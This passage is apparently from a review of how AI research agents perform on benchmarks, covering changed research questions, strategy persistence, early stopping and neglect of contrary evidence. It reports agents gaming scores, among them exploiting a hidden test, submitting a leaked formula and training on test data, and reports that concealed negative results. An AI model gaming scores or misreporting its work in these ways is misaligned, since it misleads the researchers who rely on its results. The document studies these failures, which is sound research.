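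The score combines the share of an agent's claims that match the paper's with the share of the paper's claims that it recovered. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. For each finding an agent missed, a language model proposed a cause from a fixed list, and the authors checked it. Three of these causes are close to question substitution:

- goal deviation, where the agent plans to answer a different question;
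- method deviation, where it uses a different method from the original researchers, for example by leaving out a control;
- "laziness", where it runs the experiment on very few samples.

For all four agents, most errors were either planning errors, which include the first two, or errors in drawing conclusions. The agents did best on tasks with a fairly obvious procedure, such as moving a relevant document around in a long prompt and measuring accuracy at each position. They did much worse when they had to invent a controlled comparison.

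One such task was to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for patients of some races. The original researchers removed every racial cue from the patients' notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions. The agents mostly added labels to notes that still contained other cues. This measures the effect of an extra label when the model may already have inferred the patient's race, so finding no difference is weak evidence about bias. No agent averaged more than 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero.

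Wang and colleagues write that the agents failed to set up the control in every run, but an example in their appendix shows an agent that did remove the racial cues before adding labels. It found no significant differences, though only 182 of its 500 responses were usable. At least one agent therefore tested the right question, and its conclusion may have differed from the published one because it had too little data.

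The large share of planning errors also depends partly on how Wang and colleagues classified errors. Their "method deviation" category covers any departure from the original method, even a reasonable one, and they told the model proposing causes to look for planning errors before attributing a mistake to the analysis. But plausible alternative conclusions made up at most 11% of the agents' incorrect claims, so most of their departures from the original study weren't overlooked discoveries.

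Most of these runs date from August 2025, and the models are now old. According to the judge that Fei and colleagues used, the newer Opus 4.8 still has this weakness, with experiments that didn't test their hypotheses in 46 of its 100 runs.

An agent can run a small experiment and still address the question it was asked. In another FIRE-Bench task, an agent had to find out whether language models improve their answers when asked to reconsider them, with a limit of 300 calls per model. It chose 30 questions from each of three datasets and collected three successive answers to each, which took 270 calls. It was properly open about narrowing the experiment, stating the sample size and the reason for it, and noting that one dataset was meant to be used with a search tool it didn't have.

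The experiment may still not have answered its question, and disclosing the sample size doesn't help a reader notice this. GPT-4o's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 63% to 97% after two rounds of self-correction, and the agent concluded that self-correction strongly helps stronger models with math. But the weaker GPT-3.5 had scored 83% on its first attempt. It is odd for a stronger model to start 20 points lower, which suggests that something other than reasoning, such as formatting, went wrong in GPT-4o's first answers. If the problem was formatting, the agent measured how well GPT-4o fixes its formatting.

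### When the score replaces the question

A score can make substitution easier, because the agent can treat raising the number as the whole task. In one of Fei and colleagues' scored tasks, agents had to learn from training data how to solve a family of equations. The task's documentation happened to state the exact solution to one of them. An agent submitted that formula and got almost no error without reading the training data, even though the point of the task was to learn from it.

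A team of alignment researchers saw a subtler version of this when it gave groups of four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard. Each group submitted about 200 findings over about 16 hours, and a hidden test scored each one. In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked, invented concepts. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

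The team then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked each copy what the agent was trying to achieve. Some agents had stopped looking for better ways to teach the concepts and were exploiting the hidden test or its random variation. The gaming was minor and didn't spoil the run as a whole. But the researcher had missed it despite knowing the project, because a successful run would also have produced a rising score and a stream of plausible findings.

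In another run, the agents had to train a model to have a hidden behavior that would survive later fine-tuning. The score reached its maximum almost immediately, so it was no longer useful for comparing good methods. The agents built harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the behavior survive random fine-tuning. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the result was similar.

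These agents also changed the metric, but their change brought them closer to what the researchers wanted. The team considered this its most successful run by far, and suspected that the agents worked toward the purpose of the task because they had no score left to improve. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is one task run twice. The shadow evaluations showed that removing the score doesn't reliably produce good research. The agent in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* never questioned its metric, which still had room to rise. Agents may be better at noticing that a score has stopped moving than that it measures the wrong thing.

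The team's check-ins are an imperfect way to detect gaming, because an agent can give a false account of its aims, and asking about them may change what it does or says. Still, the check-ins corrected the researchers' judgments in both directions. On a task with a noisy score, a researcher had dismissed an entire run as score-chasing, but the check-ins revealed stretches of real research.

### Why the change goes unnoticed

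An answer to the wrong question can pass most checks, and its conclusion may be true. One agent in the study by Fei and colleagues found the original paper's design online and called it replicable, but then computed a different measure with a different statistical test. Its conclusion happened to be in the same direction as the paper's, so an automatic grader that compared the conclusions gave it full marks.

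Finding the substitution means comparing the request with what the agent did, which is hard after a long run. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily, and whose runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. All 12 described struggling to reconstruct what an agent had chosen and why. One had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning.

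In another case, an agent had written a limit of 20 samples into an experiment that should have used 2,000, and the error was discovered by accident. For an accuracy near one half, that raises the standard error from about 1 percentage point to about 11. The output table would look the same unless the agent also reported the sample size or the uncertainty.

Checking the plan helps less here. The interviewees said written plans left many choices open, including which hypotheses to prioritize and how to resolve ambiguities. One interviewee confirmed that an agent had followed the plan, but later discovered an implementation error that affected the result. Reviewing a plan may reveal a badly chosen metric, but it won't reveal a sample limit that the agent adds while coding.

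Asking the agent for a summary has a similar weakness. The researcher has to know which decision to ask about, and an agent that didn't consider a shortcut important has no reason to mention it. One interviewee described these unreported choices as "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone several ways and should have told him. Another said that when an agent explained its options and reasons, he followed its first recommendation 80% of the time. So people may be willing to accept most of an agent's choices if they can see them.

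Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a workspace that displays an agent's run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why it ruled any out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat workspace with the full transcript and all the outputs. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the review less taxing. These are the participants' own ratings, and people can feel well informed about a run even if they missed a line of code that changed the question.

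## Do agents know when to give up an approach and when to persist?

Agents often drop ideas too early, before they have built anything on them. Once a project is under way, they often keep its basic approach too long and rarely replace it, even when another agent points out that it has stopped working. Many also finish with hours of their budget left. Most of the evidence comes from scored tasks, where researchers can check whether a change of approach would have helped.

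### Three errors behind the same report

In the arithmetic project, suppose the agent reports that retraining didn't fix the accuracy drop. Any of three mistakes could lie behind that report:

- The agent stayed with a failing approach, trying thirty learning rates when the training data was the problem.
- It dropped a good approach too soon, after one retraining run and a test on 40 problems.
- It stopped with budget left, although it had 50 GPU-hours and an untested idea.

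Advice that prevents one of these errors can cause another. An agent told to persist is less likely to drop a good idea, but more likely to keep trying new learning rates after the first thirty haven't helped.

How far back an agent goes when it changes course also matters. It can backtrack locally by redoing one experiment, for example after fixing a bug, or at the project level by replacing the whole approach. An agent that repeatedly backtracks locally can look responsive to evidence without ever considering whether the approach deserves more time.

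### When continuing is worth it

A simple rule is to continue with an approach as long as the next unit of effort has a higher expected gain there than on the best alternative. Suppose an agent has spent 60 of its 100 GPU-hours tuning a retraining recipe and expects 10 more hours of tuning to add half a point of accuracy. Another method has a 20% chance of adding 10 points in the same 10 hours and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected gain is 2 points and the agent should switch. The agent can't recover the 60 hours already spent, so they matter only through what they produced, such as code that lets the next experiment use fewer GPU-hours.

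The unit of effort must be long enough to produce a result. If the new method took 15 hours to set up, an agent that considered only the next 10 hours would reject it, however promising it was. Rejecting it would be right if only 10 hours remained.

The agent therefore needs to estimate how much the current approach can still gain, how much the best alternative could gain, how long each will take, and how far to trust the results so far. It should stop altogether when no option is worth the time and compute it would take. On a benchmark where unused time has no value and the agent can keep its best result, it should keep working until no remaining option is likely to help. Outside a benchmark, saved compute has value, so stopping early may be sensible.

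### How small tests discard good ideas

In another invented example, an agent has six true hypotheses. Each predicts a difference between two groups of cases, and the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but useful effect. The agent tests each hypothesis on 20 cases per group and drops it unless the result is significant at the 5% level.

With *n* cases per group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, or about 0.32 for 20 cases. A difference must exceed 1.96 × 0.32 ≈ 0.62 to count as significant, which is twice the true effect, so the test will detect the effect only about 15% of the time. If the six tests are independent, the agent will drop all six true hypotheses with probability 0.85⁶, or about 38%.

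With about 175 cases per group, each test would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That takes almost nine times as much data as using 20 per group, and an agent may reasonably decide not to collect that much for every idea. But it shouldn't treat the smaller test as conclusive. If it gave a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a non-significant result with 20 cases per group should lower that to about 47%, while the same result with 175 per group should lower it to about 17%.

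The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations gave up its six approaches in much this way.

### ResearchGym

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) turned five well-received conference papers from 2025 into tasks for agents. They kept each paper's datasets, scoring code and baseline methods but removed its proposed method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest baseline. An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per run.

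The agent beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs. The five tasks also contained 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets or settings, and the agent completed about a quarter of them on average. The table gives one of the main measures for each task, where higher is better.

| Task | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
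| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Matching images with text | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The successful run, on time-series explanation, also beat the published method by 27% on the measure shown. On the task's other main measure, it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). So the run surpassed the published solution on average, but not on every measure. It also provides little evidence about whether the agent can tell when to switch approaches. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute the success to a strong first hypothesis that the agent could steadily improve on, so it never needed a new one.

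In the other runs, the agents tended to stick with one approach. In more than 20 runs on the task of learning new classes, every method combined small trainable additions to the network with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier classes, though the agents gave the methods different names. When Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, most of the agents made no further progress and spent the time on retries.

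The paper lists seven recurring failures:

- building on a hypothesis without basic checks;
- tuning details when a larger change is needed;
- changing several things at once, which makes experiments impossible to compare;
- patching the first approach that runs instead of trying others;
- launching expensive jobs before checking the code, or leaving too little time for scoring;
- losing track of parallel experiments;
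- making more mistakes as the record of the run gets longer.

The paper calls the fourth failure on its list impatience, although the result is that agents persist too long with one approach. An agent in a hurry to get something working has little reason to look for an alternative. The list doesn't include how often each failure occurred, so it doesn't show which failures matter most.

Agents made opposite errors even in deciding whether to keep waiting for a training job. One launched three training jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, took this as failure and canceled all three after 52 minutes. Its final score was zero. Another, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, had a training job whose log stopped updating at 12:57. Six checks between 20:46 and 22:13 showed the same timestamp and file size. The agent noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed but guessed that the output was delayed,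 and it kept waiting for a job that had crashed. Both agents judged progress from a log with no new output, and neither ran a further check that could have settled the question.

An agent can also fail to separate an idea from its own implementation of it. In one set of runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the published method's central idea. For the reinforcement-learning task, the idea was to train a generator to produce extra experience for the system to learn from. The agent's plan followed this idea, but its generator never produced anything, and the final score was 71, compared with 4,102 for the published method. During the run, the agent wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state". The idea was still untested, so the agent needed to go back and repair the generator rather than abandon the idea or train for longer.

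GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and agents have become much better at engineering since, so some of these failures, such as misread logs, may now be rarer. But the tendency to stay with one approach also appears in studies of newer models.

### Seventy-four changes of strategy

The largest set of records comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, an agent gets a base model with at most 4 billion parameters, a target test such as grade-school math or coding, and 10 hours on one H100 GPU. The agent has to post-train the model, which means training it to follow instructions and do well on the test. It chooses the data and the training method.

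Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,338 of these runs in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They compared each training experiment with the next one in the same run to see whether the agent had changed its strategy, meaning the training algorithm, the data source or the sequence of training stages. It had done so in 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). In the other cases, it changed details such as the learning rate or the data format.

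The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of the model's weights on example answers, while Codex usually began with a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small part of the model. This held for every combination of base model and test.

Agents seldom switched strategies, even when their current one was clearly failing. On AIME 2025, a hard math competition, final scores stayed close to zero, yet no agent changed strategy in more than about 11% of cases. In general, switching rarely isn't necessarily a mistake, since the first strategy may be the best one.

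To find out why, Lim and colleagues ran their own experiments with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. They gave the agent a journal of its past results, a library of training advice, and a second agent that evaluated its models and suggested improvements. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap between the base model and the developer's own post-trained version, up from 49% without it. It adopted all 22 suggestions about details but none of the 21 about strategy. On the coding test, the evaluator repeatedly suggested adding reinforcement learning, and the journal recorded that the current method had stopped improving. The agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

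In another experiment, a human reviewer asked for a different strategy before training began. The agent carried it out competently, then stuck to it just as firmly, even repeating attempts that its journal listed as failures.

In the most informative test, researchers copied a run partway through and told the agent in one copy to switch to a particular alternative. They then compared its result with that of the original run, which had continued on the same remaining budget. The redirected copy did better in all three cases, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When the agent was told to reconsider its strategy but not given an alternative, it kept the old one every time.

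Lim and colleagues conclude that the missing step is the agent's decision to reconsider its strategy. That is plausible, but in the successful instruction the researchers chose both when the agent should change course and what it should try next. The agent had ignored alternatives named by the evaluator, perhaps because an agent can decline a colleague's suggestion but must obey its user's instruction. If so, the experiment shows that the agent can carry out a better strategy, but not what would make it choose one.

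The test is also small, with one copied run for each of three benchmarks and one base model. Repeated runs of the same setup often differed by several points, so the exact size of the gains is unreliable. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 because, in preliminary runs, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results or trained on the test data, so we don't know whether the newest models switch more readily.

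### Stopping with hours to spare

Many agents in PostTrainBench also quit well before the 10-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex took 53 minutes on average at its medium reasoning setting. Rank and colleagues tried giving agents 20 hours, but dropped the experiment because the agents often stopped before 10.

PostTrainBench's maintainers later added "reprompted" entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In these runs, according to the benchmark's website, a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Reprompted scores therefore measure what the model can do with the full time budget, while ordinary scores also depend on its judgment about when to quit.

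More time helps some agents. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to 10 hours, but Opus 4.5 leveled off after about five. An agent that considers only small refinements may stop because it correctly judges that they would add little. Its mistake would then be the one Lim and colleagues found, failing to consider a different strategy, and telling it to continue would mostly produce more refinements.

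One possible remedy is to have the scaffold regularly prompt a decision on whether to continue. In *LLMZero* (2026), a system that searches for training strategies, a language model compares the current training run with the best completed one every 15 minutes and must answer "continue" or "stop". The system ended 62% of runs early and saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the GPU time. The savings are worthwhile if few of the canceled runs would have overtaken the best one, but the model could easily cancel a good method that improves slowly at first. Station, an environment for research agents, guards against quitting too early by making agents commit to an approach for a set period.

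### Is it sunk cost?

People also persist with failing projects, especially ones they chose themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of the effect in language models, lists several explanations for it in people. They may count money already spent, feel the project is nearly finished, or feel responsible for the original choice.

Tests on language models mostly use short written scenarios. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then states its intention to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else. The model shows the bias if it defends the decision more strongly when the decision is its own. *CogBias* (2026) cites this work as finding that models recommend continuing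 failing projects when sunk costs are mentioned. But this test varies who made the decision, not how much they had spent, so it is weak support for a claim about sunk costs.

Reading about an earlier decision also differs from having spent two days writing code for it. Lim and colleagues thought their agent was especially resistant to changing strategy after it had spent a lot of time and compute. That fits escalation of commitment, but the resistance could also arise because, later in a run, the agent has less time left to benefit from a switch and a longer history to keep track of. A proper test would hold the files, results and remaining budget fixed and change only how much time and compute the earlier work reportedly took, or who had done it.

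### Practice without exploration

Repeated attempts at the same task are another way to study the problem. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The models could take notes between games and knew that only the last 20% of games counted toward their score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

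The strongest deck a player can choose before a game might score twice as much as the weakest. Decks can be coarsely grouped into 32 types, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some used nothing else. Bad practice results carried no penalty, so the models weren't avoiding unfamiliar decks to protect their scores. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1.

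Gemini also wasted practice time by ending games 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. The practice games were useful only for learning, so this was the same error as stopping with budget left.

A written strategy guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, and a later, more detailed version helped more. So the models were better at following good strategies than at finding them, like the agent that carried out a strategy it wouldn't have chosen. The comparison with people is rough, because the expert score comes from one experienced player.

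Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. A newer model can evidently find a very strong strategy in this game, but the scores don't show whether Astra found it through practice or while reading the card list.

### Context, training or a poor sense of time

During a long run, an agent can lose track of what it has learned because its context is compacted and recent logs crowd out earlier results. This probably explains some forgotten instructions and repeated experiments. It is a weaker explanation for staying with a failing strategy, because the agent in Lim and colleagues' study still had the negative results available in a journal and didn't act on them. It also can't explain the initial strategy, which the agent chose before it had much context to lose.

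Training is a better explanation for the initial choice. Claude Code and Codex have different habits on identical tasks, which suggests the habits come from the agent rather than the task. If their training tasks were short and rewarded completion, models may also learn to stop soon after they have an acceptable result. None of these studies tested this, and the two agents have different scaffolds as well as different models, so the scaffolds could also explain their habits.

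Agents can mismanage their time even when they can check how much is left. One agent in the shadow evaluations declared itself finished hours early, although it could check the remaining time. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 regularly checked the timer, but in one 10-hour run it misjudged how long training would take and launched a job on 203,000 examples that would have needed almost 15 hours. The job timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished with a working model.

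Copying runs partway through, as Lim and colleagues did, could help separate these explanations. The results and remaining budget would stay the same, and each copy would change one other thing:

| Change in the copied run | What a better decision would suggest |
|---|---|
| A short, accurate summary replaces the full history | The long history was getting in the way |
| The same summary attributes the work to another agent | The agent was committed to its own earlier choices |
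| The scaffold shows the time left and estimates how long each job will take | The agent had a poor sense of time |
| Another model takes over in the same scaffold | The habit came from the first model's training |

The last comparison is the hardest to interpret, because a new model may also be more capable in other ways. Lim and colleagues suggest a more direct test of training, in which developers teach a model using pairs of copied runs, where one copy continued and the other switched, and show it which choice worked better. If the model then also switched at better moments in other kinds of research, its earlier persistence was probably a trained habit. But if it only switched more often everywhere, it would start dropping good approaches too soon.

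## Do agents notice results that contradict what they expect?

Agents often notice that a result contradicts what they expected but keep their original belief. They also miss some obvious anomalies, although the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Both mistakes help explain why agents stick with failing approaches, since an unexpected result is one of the best reasons to change course.

### From a surprise to a revised belief

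In the arithmetic project, suppose the agent adds a sentence without numbers to 1,000 problems. The model usually gets 62% right, but now it gets 71%. To make good use of this result, the agent has to:

1. hold an expectation, here that the sentence will make almost no difference;
2. compare the result with it, and see that 9 points is about four times the standard error of the difference;
3. suspect either an error, such as a script that picked easier problems, or a discovery, such as extra text that really helps the model;
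4. run a check that separates the two, for example by removing the sentence from the same 1,000 problems and scoring them again;
5. revise its belief to fit the answer.

If accuracy stays near 71% without the sentence, the problems were easier. If it drops to 62%, the sentence helps.

Checking a strange result for bugs matters because bugs are more common than discoveries. Suppose 10% of first runs give a strange result because of a bug, and 2% give one because of a real effect. A strange result is then five times as likely to come from a bug. If the agent runs a check that catches 90% of such bugs, the bugs it misses affect only 1% of runs, so a strange result that passes the check is twice as likely to be real as to be a bug. An agent that skips the check will either dismiss every real effect along with the bugs or report all its strange results as discoveries and be wrong five times out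 of six.

When asked, agents can forecast the results of experiments, and in rTaste and TasteVal they did so better than simple baselines. But during a long run, an agent may never make a forecast, or may make one and not compare it with the result.

### Robots that never touched their target

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe failures they saw while running their own automated research system in more than ten scientific fields. One agent plans experiments and interprets the results, others write and run the code, and an auditor checks the work. In one robotics project, the policy (the program that controls the robot) never touched the target object in 1,280 episodes, or attempts at the task, but the system reported every episode as a normal completion.

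Even a very poor policy should make contact occasionally. If it touched the target in 1% of episodes, independently each time, it would have about a 3 in a million chance of missing in all 1,280. A count of zero is a good reason to look for a bug. "Normal completion" may have meant only that the program ran to the end without crashing. If so, the reports were accurate, but the agents were wrong to take them as a sign that the experiment had worked.

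The agents also accepted videos as valid evidence when the robots missed their targets, objects floated, or grippers closed on empty air. In another case, they knew something was wrong but misidentified the cause. A bug had inverted the reward in a search program, so the search kept expanding the worst available option. When someone asked about the poor performance, the system attributed it to the search method's normal tendency to explore. It never checked the reward values, which would have exposed the bug.

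These observations come from Sun and colleagues, who built the system. They don't report how often their agents caught or missed anomalies, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how common they are. They attribute the failures to the system having no internal model of what to expect. That seems too strong, given how well agents forecast results elsewhere. The agents may have had a reasonable expectation but never compared the result with it.

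### Planted false results

Measuring how often agents catch errors requires planting errors and counting how many they catch. Cui (2026) did this in *InquiTree*, a text environment built from 30 neuroscience papers. The agent proposes a subtopic and then a study, and the program steers it to a study from the paper and returns the result. The agent can then redo the study, explore another subtopic or draw a conclusion. Cui tells it to redo the study if the result differs from what it expected or seems unreliable.

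Cui controls how often the program returns a plausible false result that contradicts the paper. Cui counts a false result as spotted if the agent immediately redoes the study. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally redid more studies as false results became more common.

More rechecking isn't necessarily better detection. In an invented example, an agent sees 200 results, of which 20 are false:

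| | False results redone | True results redone | Share of redos that were of false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 20 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Agent B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Each agent spotted six false results. Agent A would have done as well by picking studies at random, but Agent B can tell false results from true ones to some extent. Agent B also repeats more studies as false results become more common, from 7.5% when a tenth of the results are false to 17.5% when half are, but it doesn't become any more careful.

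The models in InquiTree were more like Agent B. Cui reports that they redid true results far less often than false ones, and interprets this as too much trust in whatever the environment returned. The difference also means that a redo was some evidence that the result was false.

As a control, Cui showed the models the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time, and inside the research loop the share of false results they spotted could fall even lower. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling", meaning that the models focus on keeping the project moving and scrutinize the latest result less.

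That explanation is plausible, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. In the control, the models only give a verdict, while in the loop they choose among three actions, and redoing a study delays the project. A model could be equally suspicious in both settings and still decide to move on in the loop. As Cui describes it, the control also contained only false results, so it doesn't show how often the models would have rejected true ones. Without that figure, models that were right half the time could have been guessing or could have been fairly good at detecting false results.

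An agent that misses a false result isn't always showing poor judgment. Cui made the false results subtle enough to deceive, and reports no comparison with neuroscientists, who might also miss many of them.

### When the data contradict what the model knows

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited real datasets so that they knew how an agent should respond. They started from 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which records how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. For each question they made several versions of the data:

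- a reshuffled version with the evidence intact;
- a version with the evidence for the correct answer withdrawn, for example by deleting a gene;
- a version with the evidence reversed, so that it supported a different option.

A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had worked. The agents gave the same answer on the reshuffled data as on the original 98% of the time, so the edits themselves weren't confusing them.

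In one question, agents had to identify the gene that marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". They then swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so that PAX7 had the endothelial pattern. Opus 5.5 still answered PECAM1 in all three runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to PAX7 in all three.

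The same happened, less consistently, across the 18 questions:

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Said that withdrawn data couldn't decide | Followed reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% |

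On average, the three Claude models followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. They rated the data as fully supporting their answer in 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer. They seem to have noticed a problem when they kept the original answer, but in most of those runs they never mentioned a conflict.

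Keeping the original answer can be good science. PECAM1 is a well-known endothelial marker, so a biologist who saw PAX7 in its place would suspect that someone had mixed up the labels, and Zhang and Li had done roughly that. The question is also about which marker "was used", and the swap doesn't change what the original researchers used. The best response would report what the data show and flag the probable mix-up.

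That defense is weaker for reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell type proportions. The Claude models followed those only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was the obstacle by replacing the gene names in the ten questions about genes with meaningless identifiers. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The Claude models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could therefore read the reversed data correctly, but when it contradicted their prior knowledge, they often gave it too little weight or failed to report the conflict.

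A model can't have expectations about a gene it doesn't recognize, so hiding the names also means that no result can contradict its expectations. The 93% measures how well agents follow data when they have no expectation, and the 58% measures how well they follow it when they have one. The 58% is more relevant to a researcher who wants an agent to find something new in a well-studied field.

The format of the questions made the problem worse. When agents said they couldn't answer the question from withdrawn data, they still gave the original answer 84% of the time because they had to choose an option. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit the Claude Code agents received on withdrawn data, without lowering their accuracy on intact data. Agents may hide fewer doubts in open-ended research, where they don't have to pick from a list.

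### Graders that reward ignoring the change

A benchmark can reward an agent for ignoring its data. Zhang and Li scored every run against the original answer key, so an agent that followed reversed evidence lost credit and one that repeated the textbook answer got full marks. Exact-match scoring can't avoid this, but an LLM judge could, because it also read a condensed record of the analysis.

A judge running Claude Opus 5.5 was no better than the benchmark score at rewarding runs that followed the reversed evidence. Zhang and Li computed the probability that such a run would score higher than one that didn't follow the evidence, counting ties as half. It was 0.11 for the benchmark score and 0.12 for the judge. When they told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough, its figure rose to 0.83. The judge could evidently recognize an answer that followed from the data, but by default it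 favored answers that matched the key.

This test is somewhat artificial, since no benchmark deliberately pairs reversed data with the old answers, but some answer keys are wrong anyway. Zhang and Li began with 22 questions that the supplied data should have been able to settle, and dropped four because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer. For one of the four, the files were missing a gene needed for the answer. Training models on scores like these may teach them that remembering the published finding is as good as checking it.

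### An agent that argued itself out of the right conclusion

The largest study of how agents treat contrary evidence is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026). They tested three models, each in two simple scaffolds, in more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight domains, including molecular simulation, microscopy and the identification of unknown compounds.

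In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. Proton NMR, one of the available techniques, produces a signal for each group of equivalent hydrogen atoms, and the size of the signal shows how many hydrogens are in the group. The agent proposed a structure containing an isopropyl group, which has two identical CH₃ groups attached to the same carbon. It then simulated the spectrum that this structure should produce:

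| | Position of the signal | Hydrogens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the proposed structure | 1.46 ppm | 6 |
| Measured | 1.43 ppm | 3 |

The agent noticed the mismatch and correctly concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximations and can contain errors.

That excuse could explain the small difference in position, which a simulation can only estimate, but not the difference in the number of hydrogens, because that number comes directly from the proposed structure. The agent also listed a signal at 5.05 ppm, split into four lines, as key evidence for its answer, but the signal was a second sign that the answer was wrong. A hydrogen next to *n* equivalent hydrogens usually produces *n* + 1 lines, so four lines suggest three neighbors. In an isopropyl group, that hydrogen would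 have six neighbors and produce seven lines.

The agent compared the result with what it expected and was right to doubt its own hypothesis. It then blamed the simulation without checking, although it could have looked for a structure with one CH₃ group in that position. It did disclose the mismatch, whereas many of the reports that Fei and colleagues examined concealed negative results.

### Counting ignored evidence

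To see how common this was, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the reasoning in 626 runs. The model first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment to an answer, then linked them, for example when evidence informed a judgment or contradicted a hypothesis. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as evidence with no link to anything that followed.

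Agents left some evidence unused in 68% of the runs and never revised a hypothesis in 71%. In 26%, evidence led them to replace one hypothesis with another. The models differed considerably:

| Share of runs with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| A hypothesis revised because of evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
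| No hypothesis revised at all | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, left evidence unused most often but also revised its hypotheses most often. One likely reason is that it made more tool calls and so collected more evidence. A run counts as ignoring evidence if even one piece goes unused. An agent with a 90% chance of using each piece would leave at least one unused in 65% of runs with ten pieces and 88% of runs with twenty. The 68% figure is the share of runs with at least one unused piece, so it doesn't measure how much evidence agents ignored or whether that evidence was important.

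The 26% also needs careful interpretation, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, and some tasks only required carrying out a standard procedure. The share of contradictions that led to a revision would be more useful, but the study doesn't report it.

The labeling method probably also makes the agents look worse. Ríos-García and colleagues told the labeling model to add a link only if the text explicitly supported it and to omit uncertain ones, so an agent that used a result without saying so could appear to have ignored it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mistook a directory for a file in a molecular simulation, and they describe this belief as never revised. But a later version of its script pointed to a file inside that directory, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake without mentioning it.

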